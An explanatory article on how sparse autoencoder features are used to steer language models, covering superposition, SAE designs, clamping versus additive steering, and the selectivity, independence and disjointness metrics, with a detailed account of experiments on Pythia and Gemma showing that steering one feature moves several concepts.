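# Selectivity and independence of sparse autoencoder features in language model steering

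## What does it mean to steer a language model with a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activity. It rewrites that activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is a feature, and many features seem to correspond to single concepts. For example, one is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on bugs in computer code. Steering a model means changing its internal activity while it runs in order to change its output. One way to do this is to raise or lower a feature's value.

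If features match concepts, steering with a feature should be selective, meaning that it changes only that feature's concept. Each concept should also be independent, meaning that steering with other concepts' features does not change it. Experiments often find neither selectivity nor independence. Proposed explanations differ on which step goes wrong between training an SAE and reading the steered model's output.

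### The residual stream and superposition

Modern language models are transformers, networks that process tokens (words or parts of words) through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector for each token. Each layer uses learned matrices to compute an output from that vector, then adds the output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, which is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an edit at a middle layer can affect all the layers after it.

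Single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because you could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Interpretability researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are particular combinations of coordinates. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

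A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, too few for every concept to have its own. However, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours.

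*Toy Models* demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active often, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so one unit of a feature registers as about 0.31 units of each neighbour. This overlap causes little error because rare features are seldom active together. *Toy Models* leaves open how much of this carries over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes superposition as a form of compression in which rare or unimportant features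 share space, while frequent or important ones tend to get cleaner directions.

Superposition would also explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) uses the term polysemanticity for neurons that respond in several unrelated contexts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

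The hope of undoing superposition comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics. A long vector generally can't be recovered from a shorter projection of it, because many long vectors have the same projection. Recovery is often possible, though, if the long vector is known to be mostly zeros. So if each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, a network that has to rebuild activations from a few directions might find that list. Solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable, and an SAE only approximates a solution. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't use.

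### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write $x$ for the residual stream vector at one token, with $d$ dimensions. The SAE has $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. Its encoder turns $x$ into feature activations and its decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

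ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the thing that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train the whole network to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is a sparsity penalty. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for fewer active features. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions, without reducing the number of active features.

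This loss has no term for concepts or for what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues noted that their training did not use a feature's downstream effects, so those effects can be used to check the features afterwards, for example by steering.

The penalty above has a known side effect called shrinkage. Because it charges for the size of each activation, it pushes down the values of features that ought to be active. Two later designs handle sparsity differently:

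- A Top-K SAE keeps the *K* largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives every feature its own learned threshold. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged and those below it become zero, while the penalty counts the active features and ignores their size. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, this lets the number of active features vary from token to token, which a fixed *K* does not.

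Researchers soon applied the method to a much larger model. Bricken and colleagues extracted up to 131,072 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated across ten million tokens.

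### Where a feature's label comes from

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, sort the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the top ones. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages for each feature. For feature 31164353 of their largest SAE, the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the label fit roughly a thousand activating passages per feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit).

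Text that strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature scored well for relevance to the bridge, but weaker activations occurred on text about other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming the feature from its top examples is falsely reassuring. Templeton and colleagues are less concerned, arguing that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They concede that it is harder to measure how often text about the concept fails to activate the feature.

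Labels can also come from data that people have already tagged. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) match features to the topic tags that Stack Exchange users put on their own posts. They score each match by how rarely the feature is active without the tag, and vice versa.

With either method, the label describes the text that activates the feature, which the encoder determines. Steering uses the decoder direction, a separate set of learned numbers. It is therefore a hypothesis, though a natural one, that steering with a feature will make the model produce the concept the feature detects.

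### Two ways of turning a feature up

The simpler method adds the decoder direction to the residual stream. One picks a layer, scales the direction to length one, multiplies it by a steering coefficient $\alpha$ and adds the result:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2}$$

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) uses this form to control which language a model writes in. The vector combines the decoder directions of a few language-specific features.

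The other method, clamping, goes through the SAE:

1. Encode $x$ to get the activations $f(x)$, and decode them to get $\hat{x}$.
2. Store the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Replace the activation of feature $i$ with a chosen value $c$ and leave every other entry as it was.
4. Decode the edited list, add $e$ back, and pass the result to the next layer.

Templeton and colleagues do this at every token position. The error term is included because no SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, so a model running on the reconstruction alone could behave differently even with no feature changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, add the error back so that any change in behaviour comes from the steering alone.

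Written out, the four steps collapse into one line, because every term except the one for feature $i$ cancels:

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Clamping and adding push the model along the same direction. An added vector has the same size at every token, whereas clamping sets the feature to a fixed level and so pushes less where the feature was already active.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and an SAE without biases has three features, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. At some token, $x = (2.3, 1.5)$ and the encoder gives activations of 1, 2 and 0. The decoder returns $1 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)$, so the error is $(0.1, -0.1)$. Clamping feature 1's activation to 5 changes the decoder's output to $(6.2, 1.6)$, and adding the error back gives $(6.3, 1.5)$. The stream has moved by only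 4 units along $d_1$ because the feature's activation was already 1. Adding the direction with $\alpha = 5$ would have given $(7.3, 1.5)$.

The entry for feature 2 stayed at 2 throughout, but a later layer receives only the stream, not the SAE's list. If that layer measures feature 2 by taking the dot product of the stream with $d_2$, the result rises from 2.58 to 4.98, while the dot product with $d_3$ falls from −0.18 to −2.58. This is the same interference as in the pentagon. The overlaps should be much smaller in real models, which have thousands of dimensions, but a push several times larger than anything that normally occurs in the model also magnifies their effects.

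Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results typically required setting a feature's activation outside the range they had observed in ordinary text, and they usually tried values between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum. They guessed that a feature normally acts together with several related ones, so one feature on its own has to be turned up further. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Coefficients from different papers are not directly comparable. Mueller and colleagues also use multiples of the maximum, but Jørgensen and Hansen set raw activations between 100 and 575, and Wong and colleagues multiply a vector of length one.

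Within the workable range, the effects could be striking. With the code-error feature set to three times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet reported an error in a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real bug and gave the output that the corrected program would have produced. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The examples clearly show that the bridge feature affects how the model talks about the bridge. They are weaker evidence of precision, because they don't include measurements of what else changed, and a model that describes itself as a bridge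 has arguably changed in more than its choice of topic.

### Probes and difference-of-means directions

SAEs learn their features without supervision, whereas the usual alternatives start from a chosen concept and examples labelled for it.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from activations. A linear probe computes a single number, $w \cdot x + b$, called a logit, and a higher logit means the concept is more likely to be present. The weight vector $w$ can also be used as a steering direction. Probes are equally useful for measurement, because with a probe for each of several concepts, we can measure how much steering one concept affects the others.

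A difference-of-means direction needs no classifier. One averages the activations over examples that show a behaviour, averages them again over examples that do not, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

We then add a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream, as with a decoder direction. The vector $v$ also reflects any other property that differs between the two sets of examples.

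Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven concepts for which feature steering had already worked, building each difference vector from only one or two examples of each kind. The difference vectors steered about as well as features in two cases and failed in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing cases where features had succeeded favored features, and that difference vectors might match or beat them with more examples. Wong and colleagues cite a later benchmark for steering a model's output language, CLaS-Bench, in which difference-of-means directions consistently outperformed more complex methods. The advantage of an SAE is breadth, since one expensive training run yields directions for millions of candidate concepts, including some that nobody would have thought to collect examples for.

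### The expectation under test

Bricken and colleagues proposed early on that a good decomposition should let people say when each feature is active, and that changing a feature should affect later layers in a way that agrees with that description. If both conditions hold, people could change the network's behaviour predictably by changing the values of some features. Mueller and colleagues find that later researchers also assume, mostly without stating it, that once a method has found features that represent distinct concepts, manipulating those features should steer those concepts.

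If a feature stands for one concept, turning it up should change that concept and no unrelated ones. A sentence that becomes more positive must become less negative, but a feature for positive sentiment should not change the verb tense or the subject matter. Most steering studies cannot test this because they steer towards one concept or behaviour and score the output only for that one. Mueller and colleagues tested it on sentences labelled for four known concepts, measuring every concept each time they steered a single feature.

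## How are selectivity and independence measured?

Every sentence in the test by Mueller and colleagues has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. Mueller and colleagues turn each of the eleven values into a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense. Some of their scores compare these variables with feature activations on unaltered text. The others measure how all eleven values change when they steer with one feature.

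### The mean correlation coefficient

The simplest score measures how closely the best feature for each concept tracks it. Let $f_i$ be the activation of feature $i$ and $z_j$ the yes-or-no variable for value $j$. On training sentences, one finds the top feature $t(j)$, whose activation has the strongest correlation $\rho$ with $z_j$. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) averages the correlations of these top features on separate test sentences:

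$$t(j) = \arg\max_i \,\lvert \rho_{\text{train}}(f_i, z_j) \rvert, \qquad \mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_{\text{test}}\big(f_{t(j)}, z_j\big)$$

Mueller and colleagues average the score over each concept's values, then over the concepts, so domain, which has four values, counts no more than tense. They credit the score to *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016), a paper on recovering hidden sources from time series.

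An MCC of 1 means that every concept has a feature that rises and falls exactly with it, and an MCC near 0 means that no single feature tracks any concept. When the concepts are uncorrelated in the test sentences, as they are here by design, a high MCC also limits how much a feature can mix them, because the squares of its correlations with them cannot sum to more than 1. For example, a feature that correlates at 0.95 with the past tense can correlate at no more than about 0.31 with positive sentiment, but a feature can correlate at 0.7 with both.

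The usual version of the MCC is stricter because it pairs features with concepts one to one, using the pairing with the highest average correlation (*ICE-BeeM*, 2020). Mueller and colleagues pick the best feature for each concept separately, so two concepts can share a feature. Suppose feature A correlates at 0.7 with both past tense and positive sentiment, while feature B correlates at 0.5 with past tense and 0.4 with positive sentiment. Picking separately selects A for both concepts and gives 0.70. The best one-to-one pairing matches A with positive sentiment and B with past tense, which gives 0.60.

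A low MCC is hard to interpret because the SAE may have lost the concept, mixed it with others, or split it over several features. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial codes that spread each concept over several entries. The MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many entries as concepts to about 0.65 with ten times as many, although every concept remained fully recoverable. They also found that the MCC can be too high, for example when the concepts are correlated.

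### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

To find out why an MCC is low, Mueller and colleagues use four scores from *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022). They first train a probe to predict the concepts from all the features together. They then estimate how much each feature contributed to predicting each concept and put the results in a matrix $R$, with a row for each of the $L$ features and a column for each of the $K$ concepts. No entry is negative and each column sums to 1, so $R_{ij}$ is feature $i$'s share of the total contribution to predicting concept $j$.

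**Disentanglement** looks along the rows. Dividing row $i$ by its sum gives the shares $P_{ij}$, and the score for feature $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 - H_K(P_i), \qquad H_K(P_i) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik} \log_K P_{ik}$$

$H_K$ is the entropy of the row, which measures how evenly its weight is spread. It is 0 when one concept has all the weight and 1 when all $K$ concepts have equal weight. A feature that helps predict only one concept therefore scores 1, and a feature that helps predict all of them equally scores 0. The overall score $D$ weights each feature by its share of the total importance, so features that predict nothing don't affect it.

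**Completeness** applies the same idea to the columns:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij} \log_L R_{ij}$$

A concept's completeness is 1 when only one feature contributes to predicting it and 0 when all $L$ features contribute equally. The overall completeness $C$ is the average over concepts. Low completeness indicates feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several features.

For example, suppose there are four features and two concepts. Features 1 and 2 each carry half of the importance for tense, and features 3 and 4 each carry half of the importance for sentiment. Every feature serves one concept, so $D = 1$. Each concept is split equally between two of the four features, so $C = 1 - \log_4 2 = 0.5$. Because the logarithm has base $L$, completeness falls slowly in a large SAE as more features share a concept. With 16,384 features, $C_j$ is still 0.76 when ten share a concept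 equally, and it reaches 0.5 when 128 do.

**Informativeness** is one minus the probe's prediction error, $I_j = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\ell(z_j, \hat z_j)]$, where $\hat z_j$ is the prediction and $\ell$ the loss. Mueller and colleagues use the probe's accuracy. A high value means that the features together contain the concept, even if the probe has to combine many of them to predict it.

**Explicitness** measures how easy that reading is. One trains a series of probes of increasing capacity, from $\kappa_1$ to $\kappa_T$ (for instance, decision trees of growing depth), and plots the loss of each. If $A_j$ is the area between this curve and the lowest loss reached, then

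$$E_j = 1 - \frac{A_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_j^{b} - \ell_j^{*})}$$

where $\ell_j^{b}$ is the loss of an uninformed guess and $\ell_j^{*}$ the lowest loss possible. The score is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line as capacity grows, and it is negative if most of the improvement comes only with the most powerful probes.

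Steering depends on the combination of scores. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if all four scores equal 1, the simplest probe is linear, and there are as many features as concepts, then the features match the concepts except in order and sign. If only $I$ and $E$ equal 1, each feature may mix several concepts, which a linear probe can still separate. In the worst case, $D$ is 0 even though the probe can read every concept perfectly.

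An appendix to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows what such a mixture does to steering. Suppose that activations depend linearly on the concepts, $x = Ac$, where the vector $c$ lists the strength of each concept. Suppose also that training recovers the decoder directions only up to a mixing matrix $M$, so that they are the columns of $AM$ instead of $A$. Adding the direction of feature $k$ then gives

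$$x + AM e_k = A\,(c + M e_k)$$

where $e_k$ is a vector with 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. Concept $j$ shifts by $M_{jk}$, so one feature can move every concept. If the first column of $M$ is $(1, 0.5)$, for instance, a push that raises the first concept by 1 also raises the second by 0.5. The problem disappears only if $M$ does nothing but reorder and rescale, because each column then has a single non-zero entry.

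Mueller and colleagues reasoned that high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness should make steering selective. However, the MCC and the four scores use only the features' activations. The effect of steering depends on the decoder directions and on how the later layers respond to them, so measuring it requires an intervention.

### Feature selectivity and concept independence

Mueller and colleagues proceed as follows:

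1. They choose a top feature for each of the eleven values.
2. They clamp one of these features to a high activation, usually at a middle layer, and let the model run on.
3. At the last layer, a probe for each concept gives the probability of each of its values. They chose the last layer because it is a better guide to what the model is likely to write.
4. They record how far the log-odds of all eleven values have changed, then repeat the procedure with the next feature.

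The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They are 0 at $p = 0.5$, about 2 at $p = 0.88$ and about 4 at $p = 0.98$. On unsteered sentences, each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others, so a measured shift in tense, for example, is less likely to be a shift in sentiment that the tense probe picked up.

The results form a matrix $S$ with eleven rows and eleven columns. $S_{ij}$ is the change in the log-odds of value $j$ when one steers with the top feature of value $i$. Rows therefore stand for steered features and columns for the concepts they affect, and the diagonal holds each feature's effect on its own target. Write $G(i)$ for the set of values that belong to the same concept as $i$, including $i$ itself. The two scores are

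$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{\lvert S_{ii} \rvert}{\sum_{j \notin G(i)} \lvert S_{ij} \rvert}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{\lvert S_{ii} \rvert}{\sum_{j \notin G(i)} \lvert S_{ji} \rvert}$$

Feature selectivity is the diagonal entry divided by the rest of its row, and concept independence is the diagonal entry divided by the rest of its column. Both exclude other values of the same concept, because those have to change when the target does. In the ideal matrix, the diagonal is strongly positive, entries for other values of the same concept are negative, and everything else is zero.

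A feature can be selective while its concept is not independent. The invented matrix below has one value from each of three concepts.

| Steered feature | Past tense | Positive | Science | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Positive | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Science | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| **Independence** | 0.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 | |

The past-tense feature is the most selective of the three, since it barely changes sentiment or domain. But past tense is the least independent concept, because the other two features both shift it. Someone could therefore safely use this model to change only the tense, but not to change only the sentiment.

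Because the formulas use absolute values, a feature that made its own concept less likely could still score well. The signs in the matrix are therefore worth checking too.

### What counts as a low score

Both scores can exceed 1, because the denominator leaves out the target's own change. At a score of 1, the target changes as much as all the off-target values combined, and the score grows without limit as the off-target effects approach zero.

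A feature with no selectivity, which moves all eleven values by the same amount, would score about 0.13 on average. This baseline is calculated here and is not a figure from Mueller and colleagues. The exact score depends on the number of off-target values, which is nine for a value of voice or tense, eight for sentiment and seven for domain, so it ranges from 1/9 to 1/7. A feature can score below this baseline only by moving other concepts more than its own.

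The same arithmetic applies to a selectivity of 0.29, which is close to typical averages in these experiments. The off-target values together move 1/0.29, or about 3.4 times, as much as the target. Spread over eight values, that is about 43% of the target's movement each. The feature therefore moves its own concept a little over twice as much as the average other concept, but most of the total movement is off-target. When 0.29 is an average over many features, 43% may understate the off-target movement of a typical feature, because a few very selective features can pull up an average of ratios.

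The off-target sum also gives extra weight to voice and tense, which have only two values each. The log-odds of "past" are the negative of the log-odds of "present", so any shift in tense enters the sum twice. A feature whose only side effect was to move tense by half as much as its target would score 1 instead of 2.

### Measuring side effects in other ways

*RAVEL* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also scores an intended effect together with side effects, but it avoids extreme activations by running the model on two inputs about different entities and copying a feature's value from one run into the other. If the feature stands for a city's country, copying it from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. The Isolation score is high when the other attributes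 stay the same. The Disentangle score is a weighted average of the two, which is easier to read than a ratio because it stays between 0 and 1. However, with equal weights, a feature that did nothing would still get about 0.5, because it would have perfect isolation and no effect.

Both methods need labelled concepts. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, does without them. He adds a feature's decoder direction at the last token of many different contexts and records the change in the model's output scores for the next token, a vector $\Delta\ell_c$ for context $c$. The stability of a feature is the average of

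$$\big\lvert \cos(\Delta\ell_c, \overline{\Delta\ell}) \big\rvert$$

where $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the mean change over all contexts. It is 1 if steering always pushes the output along the same line. For collateral spread, Duan counts how many features of a second SAE, at a later layer, change by more than 0.05. He then divides the average count by the average length of $\Delta\ell_c$, so that a feature is not penalised simply for having a large effect.

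These scores can cover hundreds of unlabelled features, and Duan measured 300 in each of four models. But they do not separate side effects from natural consequences. If steering towards positive sentiment activates later features for praise and celebration, the scores count both as collateral, whereas selectivity counts only changes in concepts that should be unrelated.

### Disjointness

A feature with many side effects may still be predictable. Suppose one steers with two features at once. If they do not interact, the joint effect is simply the sum of the separate effects, and Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint. Write $p(z)$ for the probability of a concept value without steering, $p(z \mid i)$ for its probability when steering with feature $i$, and $p(z \mid i, j)$ for its probability when steering with both. Disjointness then means that

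$$p(z \mid i, j) - p(z) = \big[p(z \mid i) - p(z)\big] + \big[p(z \mid j) - p(z)\big]$$

The equation comes from *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data* (Xu, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to find interacting genes by disabling them one at a time and in pairs. The human genome has about 200 million possible pairs, but those with additive effects don't need to be tested, because the single-gene results already predict the outcome.

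Mueller and colleagues add changes in log-odds rather than in probabilities, which matters when the effects are large. Suppose a value starts at a probability of 0.5 and each of two features raises its log-odds by 2. Each feature alone raises the probability to 0.88, a gain of 0.38. Adding the two gains would give an impossible probability of 1.26, while adding the changes in log-odds gives 4, or a probability of 0.98. On the log scale, the test resembles a different condition, which Xu and colleagues call separability. Two perturbations are separable if they act on different hidden variables, and their changes to the log probability then add up. Mueller and colleagues measure how well the sums predict the joint effects with $R^2$, the share of variation in the actual changes that the prediction accounts for, where 1 means perfect prediction.

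Disjointness does not imply selectivity, as a matrix for two features and two concepts shows. The entries are again invented changes in log-odds.

| Steering with | Positive sentiment | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment feature | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Tense feature | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The last row is the sum of the first two, so the features are perfectly disjoint. But the sentiment feature's selectivity is 2.0/1.8, or about 1.1, and the tense feature's is 2.0/1.5, or about 1.3. With only one off-target value, a feature that moved both concepts equally would score 1, so neither feature is very selective. Conversely, two features might each leave the other's concept unchanged when used alone, but weaken each other when used together.

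An early version of Mueller and colleagues' paper interpreted additive effects as evidence that features act on non-overlapping parts of the activation space. The revised version describes only an absence of interaction, which is the safer interpretation. If the later layers responded linearly to steering, the effects of any two directions would add up, even if the directions were nearly identical. Additivity is therefore evidence about how the later layers respond, but it doesn't show whether the two features overlap.

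Additive effects could still help with control. If they also scaled in proportion to the steering coefficient, a second feature could be used to cancel a known side effect. In the example above, applying the sentiment feature at full strength and the tense feature at −0.9 times its strength would leave tense unchanged, since 1.8 − 0.9 × 2.0 = 0. Sentiment would rise by 2.0 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65, about a third of the original effect.

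## What happened when features for four known concepts were steered?

Calculating these scores requires text with a known value for each of the four concepts, and natural text rarely has all those labels. Mueller and colleagues therefore generated their sentences with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a sentence by replacing placeholders with phrases from a list. Each placeholder has labels that determine which phrases can replace it, so the sentences don't need to be tagged afterwards. For example, a subject labelled as fantasy and negative might become "the evil sorcerer", and one labelled as news and neutral might become "the government". Separate templates produce the active and passive voice.

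The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The four concepts allow 48 combinations of values, and by default they are almost uncorrelated across sentences. But a single word or phrase often expresses two concepts. "Celebrated" is both past and positive, and a phrase containing "evil" and "sorcerer" is both negative and fantasy. A feature that responds only to one such phrase will correlate with both concepts, so a feature that tracks a single concept has to respond to something that many different phrases share.

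To make the task harder, Mueller and colleagues also repeated the training with more sentences that were both positive and about science. This raised the correlation between the two concepts in steps from 0, where knowing that a sentence is positive doesn't help predict whether it is scientific, to 1, where the two always occur together and no method could tell them apart without further assumptions. The test sentences stayed uncorrelated, so testing would reveal whether an SAE had merged the two concepts during training.

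### The models and the SAEs

The experiment used two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues chose them because public SAEs already existed for both, trained on large collections of ordinary text. They compared these public SAEs with four kinds that they trained on their own sentences:

- ReLU SAEs, the basic design.
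- Top-K SAEs, with 128 features active at a time.
- SpADE SAEs, which activate a feature according to how close the activation vector is to a learned point. This allows for concepts that do not lie along a single direction.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences instead of from one sentence's activations.

The first three use activations from the middle layer of each model (layer 3 in Pythia and layer 13 in Gemma). SSAEs use activations from the last layer, because the theory behind SSAEs suggests that concepts are easiest to identify there.

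The SAEs differed greatly in sparsity. The table gives the share of variance each reconstruction explained and the share of features that were zero, for a training correlation of 0.1 (the public SAEs had their own training data).

| SAE | Pythia: variance explained | Pythia: zeros | Gemma: variance explained | Gemma: zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 99.7% | 54.6% | 98.6% | 49.6% |
| Top-K | 94.4% | 97.6% | 78.1% | 99.4% |
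| SpADE | 99.7% | 58.8% | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| SSAE | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Public | 99.5% | 99.8% | 93.6% | 99.6% |

The SSAE figures describe differences between activations, so they are not comparable with the others. The ReLU SAEs in this experiment are barely sparse, with about half of their features active at once, so their failures are weaker evidence about the SAEs that people normally use for steering. The Top-K SAEs are a fairer test, although the one for Gemma left more than a fifth of the variance unexplained.

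### What the activations suggested

Mueller and colleagues first checked whether the concepts could be separated. Linear probes on the middle layer detected their own concept almost perfectly and performed at chance on the others. The models therefore represent each of the four concepts in a way that a single direction can detect, and an ideal SAE could have found those directions.

The SAEs had a much lower mean correlation coefficient (MCC) than the probes, which used labels. The probes kept their lead until the training correlation reached about 0.9. Among the unsupervised methods, SSAEs scored best or close to it, and Top-K SAEs also scored well, except on positive sentiment. SSAE scores stayed level even at a correlation of 1, while probe and SpADE scores began to decline above 0.5.

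SAEs trained on the artificial sentences mostly did not beat the public ones, although Mueller and colleagues had expected them to because those sentences vary in so few ways. The public SAEs scored about as well as the best of the new ones, and they were much better at picking out the past tense in a second set of runs, which correlated it with the passive voice. A narrow training set therefore doesn't seem to be the reason for the low MCCs.

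Of the four DCI-ES scores, disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of SAE, but completeness was relatively low. This means that most features helped to predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. The SAEs scored much better than the models' raw activations.

To find out how many features each concept was spread across, Mueller and colleagues trained *k*-sparse probes, which are linear probes that can use only *k* features. They increased *k* and measured the correlation between the probe's logit and the concept label. For most of the SAEs, the correlation began to level off at about ten features, by which point the probe had recovered most of the performance of a probe trained on the full residual stream. For ReLU SAEs, the correlation was still rising at 50 features. Even a concept as simple as the past tense usually needed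 more than its top feature.

Mueller and colleagues predicted from scores like these that steering with a concept's top feature would be selective. Low completeness does not obviously count against this prediction. A concept spread over ten features might be hard to move with just one, but that feature could still be selective.

One weak point in the prediction is the disentanglement score. Joshi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the steering experiment, later showed that the score can be too high when there are many more features than concepts. In artificial codes where every entry was a mixture of concepts, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 entries per concept to about 0.80 with ten, although the codes were just as mixed. Judging by its sparsity, the Top-K SAE for Pythia has roughly 5,000 features for eleven concept values. But the number of features cannot fully explain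 the SAE's score, because the raw activations also have far more dimensions than there are concepts, and they scored low.

### Steering one feature moved several concepts

The prediction failed. Turning up a concept's top feature generally raised the log-odds of the target value, but it also changed the log-odds of many unrelated values. This happened for every kind of SAE that Mueller and colleagues steered, and more so in Gemma than in Pythia.

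In the revised version of the paper, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 for the ReLU SAE on Gemma to 0.84 for the Top-K SAE on Pythia, and the best individual features scored much higher. All the SAEs did better than the baseline of about 0.13. At a selectivity of 0.25, off-target values move on average about half as much as the target, and at 0.84 they move only about 15% as much. Someone who wants to change only the sentiment of a text might tolerate the off-target changes at 0.84, but clearly not those at 0.25.

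The difference between average and best scores suggests that selectivity varies a lot between concepts. Some features steer one concept with little effect on the rest, but the average feature does not, and no one could have predicted this from either a high MCC or high disentanglement.

Correlated training data cannot be the main cause of the side effects here. If the SAEs had learned to mix concepts that occurred together in their training data, selectivity should have dropped as the correlation between science and positive sentiment increased. Instead, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered some scores and raised others, and selectivity was already poor at 0.1, when there was almost no correlation to learn.

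The test is less sensitive than it looks, though, because the added correlation directly linked only one of the 44 pairs of values that belong to different concepts. Steering a feature for positive sentiment could begin to affect science much more without greatly changing the average over all eleven features.

The steered models' text points to such a local effect. Mueller and colleagues gave Gemma the opening "Once upon a time," and steered it with the science feature of a Top-K SAE. Without steering, the model wrote about buying a box of pencils. With a feature from an SAE trained on uncorrelated data, it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder and explained congenital heart disease. With a feature from an SAE trained at a correlation of 1, it again wrote about a girl with a heart condition but also called her "brave". The researchers report that features from fully correlated training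 data tended to change several concepts at once. There are only a handful of examples, and a single adjective is weak evidence, but they fit what one would expect from an SAE whose training data never included science without positive sentiment.

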